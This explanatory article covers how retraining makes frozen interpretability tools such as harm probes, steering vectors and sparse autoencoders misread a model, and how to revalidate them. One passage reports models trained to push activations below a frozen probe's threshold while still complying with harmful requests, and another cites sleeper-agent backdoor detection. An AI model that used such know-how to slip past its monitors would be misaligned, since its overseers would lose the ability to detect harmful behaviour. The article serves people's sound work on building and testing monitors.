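# Revalidating interpretability audit tools after a model is retrained

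## What is an interpretability audit tool, and what ties it to one version of a model?

An interpretability audit tool checks an AI model by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than the answer itself. The tool might look for signs that a request is harmful, that a reply is deceptive, or that the model is about to refuse. Auditors want this evidence as well as behavioural tests because those tests cover only the situations someone thought to test, and a model can pass them all and still act differently elsewhere. The main tools include linear probes, steering directions and sparse dictionaries. Researchers fit each tool to one checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The developer usually continues training after that, and the auditor has to decide whether the old tool still works on the new checkpoint.

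### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the question "How can I kill a Python process?" becomes eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each of the eight positions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models.

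Each vector starts out as an encoding of its token. It then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. An attention module adds information from this position and earlier ones; after that a second module, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), adds the result of a computation on this position alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it in essence as

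h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Suppose the vector had three numbers instead of 4,096. At the question mark, it might enter a layer as (1, 0, 2). Attention adds (0, 3, 0) and the MLP adds (1, −1, 0), so the activation after that layer is (2, 2, 2).

The position a tool reads matters as much as the layer. Compare the Python question with "How can I kill a person?" Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so the two prompts have identical activations in every layer at the word "kill". A tool that reads there can't tell them apart, but one that reads at the question mark might. Researchers choose different positions. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*,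 reads the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from an activation h. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset:

score = w·h + b.

The probe flags the input if the score reaches a threshold T. With w = (0.5, 1, −1) and b = −0.4, the toy activation (2, 2, 2) scores 0.6, so the probe would flag it at a threshold of 0.5. The activation (4, 1, 2) also scores 0.6. A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's component along w, so an activation can change a lot in directions perpendicular to w without changing the score.

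Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe in full how they built a probe that screens prompts for harm. They start with 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, and set a fifth aside. On the remaining 3,200, they standardise each coordinate of the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates because its values are large, and then fit w and b. They repeat this at every second layer and for eight settings of the fitting procedure, and keep the combination that best separates harmful from benign prompts in the fifth they set aside. They then run separate benign prompts through the probe (1,000 in one phase of the study, 5,000 in another) and set T so that at most 1% of them reach it.

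Each of these steps uses the old checkpoint's activations, so w, b, the means and standard deviations, the layer and T are all specific to that checkpoint. The choice of layer is uncertain even for a single model. Tsatsos found that the best layer for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 27 to 45, depending on which group of prompts was left out of the fitting.

A working probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold leftover information that later layers never use. This may not matter much for a monitor, which only has to detect the property.

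### Steering directions

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to activations, or remove from them, in order to change what the model does. The usual construction is a difference of class means. For refusal, one runs a set of prompts that the model refuses and a matched set that it answers, records the activations at the same layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

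v = mean activation (refused) − mean activation (answered).

Adding αv to the activation h during a run, where α sets the strength, pushes the model towards refusing. Removing v means subtracting the part of h that lies along v, which leaves h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v. If behaviour changes as predicted, the auditor has evidence that the direction causally affects it, which a probe alone cannot provide. Barez and colleagues caution that the intervention may disturb several features at once, so a successful result doesn't prove that the auditor has found the mechanism.

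The same vector can also serve as a detector, with the projection of activations onto it used as a score. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction built only from a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired with a yes answer and a no answer, separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it almost perfectly.

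A steering direction is tied to a checkpoint by v itself, the layer and position that worked best, and α. It also depends on the weights of the layers above, which no file records as a dependence, because the added vector takes effect only through those layers.

### Sparse dictionaries

Unlike a probe or a steering direction, a sparse dictionary doesn't require someone to name the property in advance. It is a large set of directions, called features, that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by rebuilding each activation, as closely as it can, from a few features at a time.

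Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length took a fixed value. An encoder then computes how strongly each feature i is present, and a decoder adds the features back up:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i), and x ≈ c + Σ f_i d_i,

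where x is the rescaled activation, ReLU replaces negative values by zero, d_i is the direction of feature i, and c is a fixed offset. Training penalises the error of the rebuilt activation and also the total amount of feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so a fair amount stayed outside the dictionary. About 65% of the features in that largest dictionary never fired at all over a sample of ten million tokens.

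People, or a second language model, label each feature after reading the texts that make it fire most strongly. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary is named after the Golden Gate Bridge because it fires on mentions of the bridge. Each label is inferred from one model's responses to one collection of text, and is stored in a table alongside the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues specify that their model is the fine-tuned version 3.0, released on 4 March 2024.

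| Tool | What researchers fit it on | Parts specific to the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for labelled prompts, then scores of benign prompts for the threshold | w, b, means and standard deviations, layer and position, T |
| Steering direction | Activations for two contrasting sets of prompts | v, layer and position, strength α |
| Sparse dictionary | Activations over a large body of unlabelled text | Encoder, decoder, scaling factor, layer, feature labels |

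A frozen tool is one that an auditor applies to a later checkpoint with all of these parts unchanged.

### What developers do to a model afterwards

Retraining means any further training that changes the weights, including training that adds new ones alongside the old. The common kinds are:

- Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good replies.
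- Preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For mathematics or code a program can often check the answer and assign the reward.
- Distillation, here meaning fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study this way, from 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.
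- Adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. The best known is low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021). Beside a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, with 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 trains two thin matrices with 131,072 entries between them. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights.

These steps happen in sequence, and many models can be trained from one base model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the checkpoints from every training stage of a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters: the base, three stages of a reasoning model, three of a chat model, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. The order of stages also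 varies between model families. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 had preference tuning before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, had reinforcement learning first.

Quantization updates a model without training it further. It stores the existing weights at lower precision, typically 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16, and the rounding error shifts the activations a little. *QLoRA* (2023) describes a 4-bit version that converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation. The method also trains an adapter on top of the quantized model, so it combines quantization with training.

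A new release can also change a model's configuration or the text added to its prompt. Of the 18 numbered pairs of public checkpoints that Shire and Kim compared, seven differed in configuration, for instance in how the model encodes token positions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unlike Llama-3-8B-Instruct, inserts a default system message before the user's text, so a frozen tool is applied to a different input as well as a different model.

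### Ranking and thresholds

Two kinds of metric describe how well a probe works, and they can lead to different conclusions. The table gives invented scores for ten prompts, with a threshold of T = 1.0. In the last column, every score has dropped by exactly 1.

| Prompt | True class | Score | Score minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 (flag) | 2.1 (flag) |
| B | harmful | 2.4 (flag) | 1.4 (flag) |
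| C | harmful | 1.9 (flag) | 0.9 |
| D | benign | 1.5 (flag) | 0.5 |
| E | harmful | 1.2 (flag) | 0.2 |
| F | benign | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| G | harmful | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| H | benign | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| I | benign | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| J | benign | −1.3 | −2.3 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, which is 4 of 5, or 80%, in the first column of scores. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, which is 1 of 5, or 20%. These two rates make up the operating point, and both depend on T.

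AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) does not depend on T. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. The five harmful and five benign prompts here form 25 pairs. A, B and C each score above all five benign prompts, E scores above four, and G scores above three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

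After the drop, the ranking is the same and AUROC is still 0.88, but the probe now flags only A and B, and its true-positive rate has halved to 40%. More generally, Shire and Kim point out that an update that moves every score by the same amount cannot change AUROC, however much it changes the number of prompts that cross the threshold.

In deployment, the false-positive rate has to be low because most traffic is harmless. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% gives 999 false alarms, and the 20% rate in the table would give 19,980. Setting a threshold for a 1% rate requires many benign prompts. Even with 1,000 of them, Shire and Kim's threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score.

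### The assumption behind reuse

Anyone who applies a frozen tool to a new checkpoint assumes that the new checkpoint represents the property much as the old one did. Tsatsos calls this the preserved-representation assumption and states it for probes. It holds if the successor's representation of harmfulness stays close enough to the base model's that a linear classifier fitted to the base model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Duan describes the same assumption as an implicit contract between the monitor and the model it monitors.

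The assumption has some basis. Tsatsos cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly kept the base model's computations and added to them. Still, a model could keep most of a representation but shift it enough to cause errors in a classifier with fixed weights, and distillation is a heavier intervention than the fine-tuning in those studies. Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that activations at different checkpoints may use different coordinates, and that a probe or sparse autoencoder from one checkpoint degrades on another.

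People want the assumption to hold because otherwise they have to repeat a lot of work. Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months. Further training takes much less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining followed by about 9 days of further training, and they ran each stage several times with different settings. Building a new probe for every checkpoint means finding labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe again. Rebuilding a dictionary can mean learning millions of features again and then labelling them. The question also matters outside research, since Shire and Kim cite Kramár and colleagues, who say their findings informed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini.

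How much has to stay the same depends on the tool. A probe used only for ranking must still score harmful prompts above benign ones along w. If the probe has a fixed threshold, the level and spread of its scores must also stay the same. Each dictionary feature an auditor relies on must still fire on the kind of text its label was based on. For a steering direction, the layers above it must respond to v as they did before. A new checkpoint could easily meet the first of these conditions and fail the rest.

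## How does retraining make an unchanged tool misread the model?

Run one prompt through both checkpoints, and call its activation h in the old one and h′ in the new one. A frozen probe applies the same w and b to both, so the offset cancels and the score changes by

s′ − s = w·(h′ − h).

The toy probe with w = (0.5, 1, −1) scored the activation (2, 2, 2) at 0.6, just above its threshold of 0.5. If retraining moves that activation to (2, 1.8, 2), the score falls to 0.4 and the probe no longer flags it. If retraining moves it to (4, 1, 2) instead, about eleven times as far, the score stays at 0.6. Whether a probe still works therefore depends less on how far activations move than on how much of the movement lies along w, and on whether the activations for harmful and benign prompts move alike.

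Activations shift because retraining changes the weights of the attention and MLP modules that produce them, and a change in an early layer carries through to every later one. Even a low-rank adapter, which changes each weight matrix in only a few directions, can have wide effects because the changes from many matrices add up and pass through non-linear steps.

Ordinary training also doesn't keep activations fixed, because the loss depends only on the model's output. If the whole residual stream were rotated, and every weight that reads from it were rotated to match, every activation would change but the output for every prompt would stay the same, apart from some details of how models normalise their activations. Later layers can compensate for changes in the activations because training updates them too, but it doesn't update the probe, which is outside the model.

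### All activations shift together

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. At a threshold of T = 2.33, the probe flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

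A translation adds the same vector t to every activation, which changes every score by w·t. If w·t = −1, the class means become −1 and 2. The ranking is the same, so AUROC is still 0.983, but the true-positive rate falls to 37% and the false-positive rate to 0.04%. The probe fails open (it flags too little). If w·t = +1, the probe fails closed (it flags too much). It catches 95% of harmful prompts but also flags 9.2% of benign ones, about nine times as many as before.

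Researchers can check what is still readable by training a new probe, called a refit probe, on the later checkpoint's activations. If retraining translated all the activations by the same vector t, the refit probe can keep the old w and needs only a new offset, b − w·t. Shire and Kim measured threshold failures of this general kind in public model updates.

A translation in a random direction would usually do little harm, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any fixed direction is typically about 1/64 of its length. But training can shift activations along the harmful direction, w, if the probe's score is part of the objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to lower a frozen probe's harmfulness score. The training loss went to zero while the models kept complying with many harmful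 requests. Activations for both classes had moved below the probe's boundary, but new probes could still separate them. This is a special case, because ordinary retraining doesn't deliberately push activations along w.

### The class direction turns

The class direction runs from the mean benign activation to the mean harmful one. Suppose w lies along it in the old checkpoint, and retraining rotates the class direction by an angle θ without changing its length. Only the component along w contributes to the separation between the mean scores, which therefore shrinks from 3 to 3 cos θ. If the spread within each class is unchanged, AUROC becomes Φ(3 cos θ/√2). The table also assumes that the benign mean does not move, which keeps the false-positive rate at 1%.

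| Rotation | Separation | AUROC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.979 | 71% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 | 55% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1% |

A moderate rotation barely lowers AUROC, because the cosine falls slowly at first and the two classes started far apart. It lowers the true-positive rate much more, because the threshold lies where harmful scores are dense. Refitting realigns the probe's w with the class direction and brings the probe back to 0.983.

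The angles of 17° and 35° are the smallest and largest rotations that Tsatsos measured between four base models and their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82% to 86% of the successor's class separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. One possible reason is that the rule assumes w lies along the class direction, which needn't be true of a fitted probe. Logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class differ a lot, so the class direction can turn within those directions with little loss of separation.

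Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. The rotation therefore looks more like a general reorganisation of the activations than an effect specific to harmfulness.

### Activations grow or shrink

If retraining multiplies every activation by a positive factor c, the new score is

s′ = c·(w·h) + b = c·s + (1 − c)·b.

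The order of the scores can't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983, but the operating point does change. With b = 0 and c = 0.8, the harmful scores have mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.8. The probe catches 53% of them, and its false-positive rate is about 0.2%. With c = 1.25, it catches 87%, and its false-positive rate is about 3%, triple the rate before retraining.

The offset can make this much worse. If b = −5, shrinking the activations by a fifth also lowers every score by 1, and the true-positive rate drops to 12%. Probes that standardise their inputs can have the same problem. They subtract the old checkpoint's mean, so when the true mean has shrunk, they subtract too much or too little from every prompt's activations. A pure change of scale in the activations therefore also shifts the probe's standardised inputs.

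Refitting the probe corrects for all of this. But if some coordinates grow more than others, the class direction also rotates, and the frozen probe's AUROC can fall.

### The information disappears

All the cases so far are examples of drift, where the information is still in the activations but in a place or at a scale that the frozen tool doesn't read correctly. Erasure means that even a refit probe can no longer read the property. If harmful prompts end up with the same distribution of activations as benign ones, both the frozen and refit probes have an AUROC of 0.5, and the frozen probe flags 1% of each class.

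A rotation of 90° produces exactly the same figures for the frozen probe. Someone who tests only the old probe can tell that it is stale, meaning that its performance has dropped below their chosen criterion, but not why. Refitting the probe can distinguish between the two explanations, within limits. A non-linear probe might still succeed where a refit linear one fails. A refit probe that works may rely on a different cue that correlates with the label in the new activations, so its success doesn't prove that the old representation survived.

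### A representation appears that the tool never read

Retraining can also add a new way of encoding the property while leaving the old one in place. Suppose 20% of harmful prompts are now separated from benign ones only along a new direction u, perpendicular to w. The frozen probe gives these prompts the same scores as benign ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.983 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.886, and its true-positive rate is 60%.

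An auditor would see those figures only with a test set that contains the new kind of prompt. On the old test set, the probe still has an AUROC of 0.983 and catches 75%. Refitting on the old labelled prompts doesn't help, because they contain nothing that separates along u. Even with examples of the new kind, a single linear probe has to compromise between w and u. If the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along each direction, the best compromise has an AUROC of about 0.945.

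Refusal may be a real case. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that the way a model computes refusal depends on its post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

The next table compares the worked cases. The old probe started with an AUROC of 0.983, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

| Movement | AUROC of frozen probe | Operating point of frozen probe | Refit probe |
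|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, all scores down by 1 | 0.983 | TPR 37%, FPR 0.04% | 0.983, with the same w and a new offset |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.967 | TPR 61%, FPR 1% | 0.983, with a new w |
| Rescaling by 0.8, with b = 0 | 0.983 | TPR 53%, FPR 0.2% | 0.983 |
| Erasure, harmful prompts become like benign ones | 0.5 | TPR 1%, FPR 1% | 0.5 |
| New representation for 20% of harmful prompts | 0.886, or 0.983 on an old test set | TPR 60%, FPR 1%, or no change on an old test set | Up to about 0.945, if its training data include the new kind |

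Real updates combine these movements, and the effects differ between tools. Each feature of a sparse dictionary works like a probe with a threshold of 0, because the dictionary's encoder uses a ReLU. A translation that lowers a feature's pre-ReLU value from 0.4 to −0.1 therefore switches it off. A translation doesn't affect a steering vector computed as a difference of means, because it shifts both means equally and cancels in the subtraction. But if the class direction rotates by 30°, adding the old vector pushes with only 87% of its strength along the new direction and 50% perpendicular to it.

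### Evidence from continued training

The most direct test of which movements occur is in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a paper mainly about written explanations of activations. Dingeto fitted probes to models, trained the models further, and then applied the old probes again. Within 1,500 steps of further training, the old probes performed close to chance for all three random seeds.

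The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions to collect about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map from one set to the other:

h ≈ A·h′ + a,

where A is a matrix and a is a fixed vector. The fit needed no labels. With the new activations mapped back in this way, the old probes worked as well as they had originally. The map succeeded in all nine cases that Dingeto tried, including pairs of models trained from different random seeds, where probes had also failed to transfer.

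Dingeto then restricted the map to see how much of it was necessary. A pure rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the space with a change of rank 16 to 64, where rank is the number of independent directions involved. Changes of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, so the probes had not failed because of one or two displaced directions.

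These figures need careful interpretation. Dingeto doesn't state which model the drift test used, but the seeds match a set of very small transformers with 8 layers and 256 numbers per activation. These were trained on synthetic stories with slots for details such as a character's name or a place, and the probes had to pick the right word for each slot. With that many classes, even a translation can scramble the answers, because it adds a different amount to each word's score. Training runs on these models could be as short as 3,000 steps, so 1,500 more steps is a lot. The split between rotation and other changes also rests on only three pairs of models. One pair was an earlier and later checkpoint of the same model. The other two compared models trained from different seeds, and there is no reason to expect those to share coordinates.

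Results from larger models also indicate that the lost performance is mostly due to drift. In a sample of 42 cases from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Duan found that refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan's two-dimensional plots of the activations show that the classes are still separate but have moved from their old positions. The plots don't show which directions moved.

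Some kinds of training do erase information that probes read. Dingeto trained small models to bring their activations closer to a reconstruction made from a written explanation. At every strength tested, refit probes lost accuracy. The models still predicted text as well as before, so a standard check of language ability would have missed the change.

In another experiment, Dingeto took Pythia-160M, a public model, and attached extra linear classifiers during training to keep the presence of certain words readable from its activations. Refit probes then reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on those words. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training, the AUROC fell to 0.83 to 0.85 within 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000. A model that never had the extra classifiers stayed at 0.77 to 0.80 throughout, and words the classifiers had not covered stayed at about 0.80.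 The extra information had little influence on the model's behaviour, which may be why it faded so quickly. Each run used a single seed.

### Behaviour can change long before the representation does

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how long a representation lasts after training stops the behaviour that goes with it. They trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols expand, level by level, into sequences of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six, without explicitly penalising the other three.

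Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions the models generated belonged to the deleted set, but this share quickly fell to almost zero. To test the representation, the researchers replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations for the two versions. The activations stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, the models hardly ever produced the deleted expansions but could still interpret them and use them to predict what came next. This ability decayed only much later.

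The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η. The models were trained with the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly η per step regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, the steps partly cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten should make a steady process ten times slower and a random one a hundred times slower.

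Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates. The behaviour disappeared according to the 1/η rule, and the representation according to the 1/η² rule. They conclude that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise in the weight updates erodes the representation. In a further test, they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representation still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented the decay, and weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could speed it up.

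The gap between the two timescales also appeared in natural language, though less dramatically. A 34-million-parameter model learned English and French, then trained on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated after that. For two coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers report a similar separation only in limited cases. They did not study reinforcement learning.

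What Luo and colleagues call representational drift is closer to slow erasure, and a frozen probe could go stale well before the information is erased, as Dingeto's did while the information was still intact. Luo and colleagues compared activations within one checkpoint and fitted new linear probes at each checkpoint. Neither measurement would detect a rotation or translation that affected all inputs alike.

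The fast process can cause a different error, even if the activations a probe reads don't change. Suppose researchers fit a probe to predict whether a model will refuse a request, and a developer then trains the model to refuse less. If the later layers change first, the probe still reads the old representation correctly and gives the same scores, but those scores no longer match the model's behaviour.

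## Do probes still tell the two classes apart on the next checkpoint?

The two largest tests of frozen probes got different results. Duan found that nearly half of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning, while Tsatsos found almost no loss after distillation or instruction tuning. Both measured how well the probes rank examples, so a decision threshold that no longer fits can't explain the difference.

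### After quantization and adapters

Duan fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties:

- harmfulness, using labelled prompts from a public set called WildGuardMix
- personal data, using texts that do or don't contain it
- high stakes, using synthetic texts built from matched templates
- refusal, using XSTest, a public set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound like them.

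Despite its name, the refusal probe learns from labels that describe the prompt, not from whether the model refused it.

Each probe reads one of six layers, and Duan fitted it five times on different subsamples of the training data. The updates were five kinds of quantization, three rank-16 adapters (trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal data), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a safety adapter trained on a 4-bit model with QLoRA. Each combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample is a cell, and there were 2,520 cells. Before the full run, Duan decided to count a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

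After quantization, 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) had a big drop, and none became unusable. After fine-tuning, 43% of the cells with ordinary adapters and 54% of those with QLoRA had a big drop, and about 14% became unusable. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells with a big drop stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

The number of cells makes these rates look more precise than they are. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model. The merged and unmerged versions of each adapter failed in almost exactly the same cells, because merging barely changes what the model computes. However, Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, so the damage wasn't due to one unlucky run.

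The property mattered about as much as the update:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan's rates for each property pool all the updates, and a third of those cells are quantization. The last column excludes quantization, using Duan's totals. Most of its entries are ranges because the totals don't show how the 16 drops after quantization were divided among three of the properties. Someone who fine-tunes a model and keeps an old personal-data probe should therefore expect a big drop in more than 80% of cases, rather than the pooled rate of 57%.

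AUROC can also understate the damage to a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUROC, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The drop in true-positive rate is a noisy estimate, because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts and a 1% rate depends on one or two of them.

Most of the loss was drift: as noted earlier, refit probes recovered a median of 98% of it in the cells that Duan checked.

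### After distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the model that DeepSeek distilled from it and the developer's own chat model. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, always tested them on a kind of prompt missing from their training data, and chose the layer using the base model alone. The table gives the AUROC of the frozen probe and of a refit probe at the same layer.

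| Base model | On the base model | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refit | Instruction-tuned: frozen | Instruction-tuned: refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the class direction rotated by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUROC. Larger rotations tended to go with slightly worse results on XSTest, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.003 for the four largest rotations (31° to 35°).

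With only 450 prompts, a modest loss of accuracy is still possible. For the distilled models, the lower ends of the 95% intervals range from −0.006 to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data. He reports similar observed accuracy and doesn't claim equivalence.

The result held on prompts from other sources. The AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

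A frozen probe can improve on the new model and still miss some of the separation a refit probe would find. The largest gain came from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, where the frozen probe rose from 0.702 to 0.755 on OR-Bench, while a refit probe reached 0.815. Instruction tuning had made the two classes easier to separate, and the frozen probe picked up slightly less than half of the improvement. Comparing the frozen probe only with its own past score would hide the shortfall.

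### What the transferred probes were reading

A probe could transfer well because it detects alarming words in the prompt, which are the same for every checkpoint. Tsatsos tested this with a classifier that uses only the prompt text. The best version counts sequences of three to five characters and was trained on the same prompts as the probes.

On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes on the base models beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's 95% interval overlaps the classifier's, so that probe may have detected nothing beyond the words in the prompts.

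At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions such as a request for health tips. They were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful. This fault transferred to the distilled models along with the ability to tell the two classes apart. On those models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, though the change in how many prompts cross the threshold is separate from how well the probes rank them.

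Transfer therefore shows only that a probe still does what it did before. Duan reports no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the probes in that study detect beyond what is in the text.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned, 2 and 7 billion parameters | Base, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
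| Update | Quantization, adapters | Distillation, instruction tuning |
| Property | Four, including XSTest's unsafe prompts | XSTest's unsafe prompts |
| Token position | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last eight tokens of raw text |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | Best layer on the base model |
| AUROC before the update | Medians of 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench |

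**Layer selection.** An auditor would normally use the best layer, but Duan's rates include every layer where the probe started at 0.75 or above. This could make frozen probes look worse than they would be in use. Tsatsos also tested every layer, using a simpler probe based on the class direction itself, and the largest loss at any layer of any model was 0.030. Careful layer selection therefore doesn't explain why his probes kept working. Duan doesn't report results for the best layers alone, so it is unknown whether careful selection would have kept those probes working too.

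**Baseline AUROC.** The same loss of separation lowers AUROC more when a probe starts with a lower AUROC. Here separation is d′, the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations, which was 3 in the earlier worked cases. By the formula used there, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), Duan's median refusal probe starts with a d′ of about 3.5, which must fall by 1.2 to lower its AUROC by 0.05. The median personal-data probe starts at 1.45, and its d′ has to fall by only 0.27. Some of the contrast between the two therefore comes from the criterion, but the rest looks real. Converted to d′ with the same formula, the median changes amount to about 31% of the separation for personal data and 8% to 12% for the other three properties. These are rough calculations from medians, and Duan does not report them.

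Baseline AUROC can't explain why the two studies disagree. Tsatsos's probes started with a lower AUROC than Duan's harmfulness probes, so an equal loss of separation would have lowered their AUROC more, but it barely fell.

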